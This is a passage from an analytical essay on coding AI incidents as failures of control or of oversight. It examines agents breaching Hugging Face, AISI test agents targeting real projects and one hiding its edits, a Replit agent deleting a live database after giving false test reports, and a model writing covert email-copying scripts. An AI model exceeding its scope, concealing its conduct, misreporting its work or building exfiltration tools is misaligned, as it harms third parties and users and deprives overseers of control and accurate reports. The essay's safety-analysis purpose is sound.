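People could probably have stopped the break-in if they had known in time what the agents were doing. OpenAI says its current monitoring would have paged the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face, and the July response shows that staff could stop the runs. But the responders in June had an alert, linked it to the evaluation and let the evaluation continue. Better monitoring would have helped only if the people who received the alerts had also been more willing to halt a run. OpenAI now expects responders to pause an activity if they cannot establish within 30 minutes that an alert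 is false.

If the agents had worked separately on their assigned targets, leaving a week of tests unmonitored would have mattered little and harmed nobody outside the company. Instead, about 1,200 agents used the main message board during the period METR studied, and about 700 joined the attack.

METR's search found between three and six cases in which an agent considered alerting humans to another agent's misconduct, but none of these agents tried to do so. Some thought reporting was not their task, and others saw no easy way to report. A reporting channel might therefore improve oversight, though nobody knows how many agents would use it.

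### The British cyber tests

The scope is less clear in the tests at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI). AISI's *Incident Report* says that the institute had deliberately allowed internet access and switched off the developers' filters against dangerous hacking. Out-Law, a legal news service, quotes AISI's technical report as saying that the agents were not "explicitly told what they were prohibited from doing on the internet". Arguably, the agents used access they had been given and broke no rule.

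That argument is weak because AISI allowed the access so that agents could download tools for solving a simulated challenge. Agents instead took 19 actions against real people and organisations, including the attempt to get malicious code into an open-source project. AISI had no authority to permit these actions, just as Anthropic had none to permit its models' break-ins, so control failed. The missing instruction was still one of the causes, as were faulty prompts in some runs, which led agents to believe that they could not solve the challenge by permitted means. However, some agents went beyond their scope even when they had everything they needed.

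The actions began on 25 July, and AISI's general security monitoring raised the alarm on 28 July, up to about three days later. Oversight failed because AISI had records of the runs but no monitor designed to watch them as they happened.

One agent also hid its conduct, but from outsiders. When people publicly questioned its proposed code change, it edited its earlier activity to look harmless. AISI could still reconstruct the agent's actions from the transcripts. A database that records only "concealment: yes" would wrongly suggest that the agent had deceived its operator, so the record needs to specify whom the agent deceived.

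AISI ended the runs within an hour of the alert, so earlier detection would have let people stop most of this conduct, though probably not the first action. If the agents had stayed within the challenge, the lack of live monitoring would have done no obvious harm. These answers are the same as for Hugging Face, although AISI acted on its alert at once. The outside maintainer protected the public by refusing the malicious code, but that is not evidence of how well AISI was monitoring its own agents.

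### The Replit database

In July 2025 the investor Jason Lemkin was building an application with a coding agent from the software company Replit. He wrote on X that he had repeatedly told the agent to change nothing without his permission. The agent nevertheless deleted the application's live database, which held records on more than 1,200 executives. It then told him that he could not restore the data, but Replit's restore function worked when he tried it. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, publicly acknowledged the deletion and called it unacceptable.

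Control failed because the agent broke an explicit instruction. Lemkin learned of the deletion only after it happened. He also said the agent had earlier covered up faults with invented data and false test results. Oversight had therefore failed before the deletion, because he was relying on reports that misrepresented the agent's work.

The false statement about restoring the data is difficult to classify. It misled Lemkin about whether he could recover it, but it did not conceal the agent's conduct, because he already knew about the deletion. The agent may have been wrong about how Replit's databases worked. A coder should record the statement separately as false information that could have delayed the response, and should not treat it as proof that the agent was hiding something.

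As at PocketOS, the deletion probably happened too fast for better visibility to help. Requiring Lemkin's approval before the command ran would have helped, but that would have added a barrier as well as visibility. Lemkin's lack of visibility would have mattered even if the agent had never touched the live database, because he might have released software that he wrongly believed had passed its tests.

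Both answers are the opposite of those for Hugging Face, even though the two incidents would get the same labels. Replit announced repairs that included separating development databases from live ones and offering a mode in which users could plan with the agent without letting it change anything. These are sensible repairs for the failure of control, but they don't make the agent's test reports more accurate.

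### The email scripts that never ran

In November 2026 OpenAI disclosed that an internal research model had written scripts for secretly copying outgoing emails to an unauthorised address. Schock (2026) describes the incident in *OpenAI-Agent baute Skripte für heimliche Mail-Blindkopie*, based on the company's report. During training, the model was asked to write a document about health and fitness priorities. Partway through, software replaced the earlier conversation with a summary. The model then began looking for a script about vehicle costs that the user had never mentioned. When it found none, it proposed a helper program that would add an extra recipient to emails, which it called an "attacker" in its reasoning.

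OpenAI says that nobody ran the scripts, no email left the system and the incident did not affect customers. There was therefore no out-of-scope effect. But the agent had gone beyond reasoning by writing programs that its task did not call for and that targeted other people's correspondence. This is a failure of control at an early stage. Grouping it with commands that a barrier stopped would be misleading, because no barrier had to stop the scripts.

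In the Tencent experiment, the summaries omitted the agents' limits, but this agent seems to have lost the task itself. That loss does not fully explain the failure, because Schock reports that the model continued its mistake after seeing the real task. IT-Online lists a related case in which an unreleased OpenAI model inserted unrelated instructions into 27 summaries of its own work, so summaries can also add false instructions.

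The correct entry for oversight is "unknown" until the assessor knows when the model wrote the scripts and when a responsible person first saw them. No email left, but this does not establish that anyone was watching. The scripts would have hidden the copies from the emails' senders, but may themselves have been plainly visible in the training logs, so the planned secrecy does not establish that oversight failed.

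The counterfactual questions are easier to answer. Seeing the scripts in time would have been enough, because people could then have deleted them before anyone ran them. If the model had written the health document as asked, failing to read its log would have had no serious consequence.

### Comparing the four results

| Incident | Control | Oversight | Would timely sight have let people stop it? | Would the missing sight have mattered in scope? |
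|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | Failed | Failed from 8 to 19 July | Yes, if they had chosen to act | No |
| AISI's cyber tests | Failed | Failed for up to about three days | Yes, after the first action | No |
| Replit | Failed | Failed | No | Yes |
| Email scripts | Failed, without an outside effect | Unknown | Yes | No |

All four incidents would count as failures of control if labelled by their most direct cause, but three would count as failures of oversight if labelled by the first failure. In those three, OpenAI had concentrated its monitoring of models' reasoning on coding work rather than research runs, AISI had no live monitor, and Replit's agent had already given false reports. The first failure in the email case is unknown. Depending on the labelling rule, the same incidents could be reported as cases of agents that nobody can control or of companies that don't watch their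 agents.

### Whether two labels blur responsibility

A reasonable objection to recording both failures is that it can let everyone avoid blame. The team that trained a model can say the monitoring team should have caught the problem, and the monitoring team can say the model should never have caused it. With a single label, an investigator at least has to decide which failure mattered most. Managers also get one clear priority, whereas a database full of double labels may not show them where to spend money.

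A single label does not settle responsibility even where somebody has to pay compensation or face punishment, which is where the objection is strongest. If AISI's incident counted only as a failure of control, readers might blame Anthropic, whose Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 actions, even though AISI had allowed internet access, switched off the filters and given no explicit prohibition. Courts can also deal with two failures at once, as the French courts did with the trader Jérôme Kerviel and his bank.

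An argument for using both labels is that a single one can obscure the need for a repair. After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI planned work on containment, monitoring, model training and incident response. Someone who labelled the incident only as a control failure would see why the company needed better containment and training, but not why it needed better monitoring. With only the oversight label, they would see the need for better monitoring but not for the other two. Similarly, someone who recorded only the deletion at Replit would have no reason to ask whether anybody had dealt with the false test results.

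The argument about repairs is stronger for an incident database because its main purpose is to help prevent the next incident. The worry about responsibility is still valid, and the database can address it by recording who was responsible for each failure and when the failure began. A third label or a stricter choice between two would not resolve it. For AISI's tests, the control entry could name both the developer that trained the model and the institute that set its limits, while the oversight entry would name only the institute.

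Coders should also use double labels sparingly. If they add "oversight" whenever people learned of an action after it happened, nearly every incident will have both labels and the distinction will be useless. Asking whether the loss would have been prevented if someone had seen the action in time helps avoid this. When an agent deletes a database in seconds, the coder can still record that nobody saw it in time, but should note that seeing it sooner would not have been enough to prevent the loss.

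Neither label covers the decision of 27 June, when OpenAI's responders found agents misusing the repository and advised that the run could continue. The agents had exceeded their scope, and people had seen enough to investigate, but the response then failed. A database needs a separate field for failures of response. Without one, a company could buy more monitoring after such an incident, and its staff could get the next alert sooner but still let the run continue.
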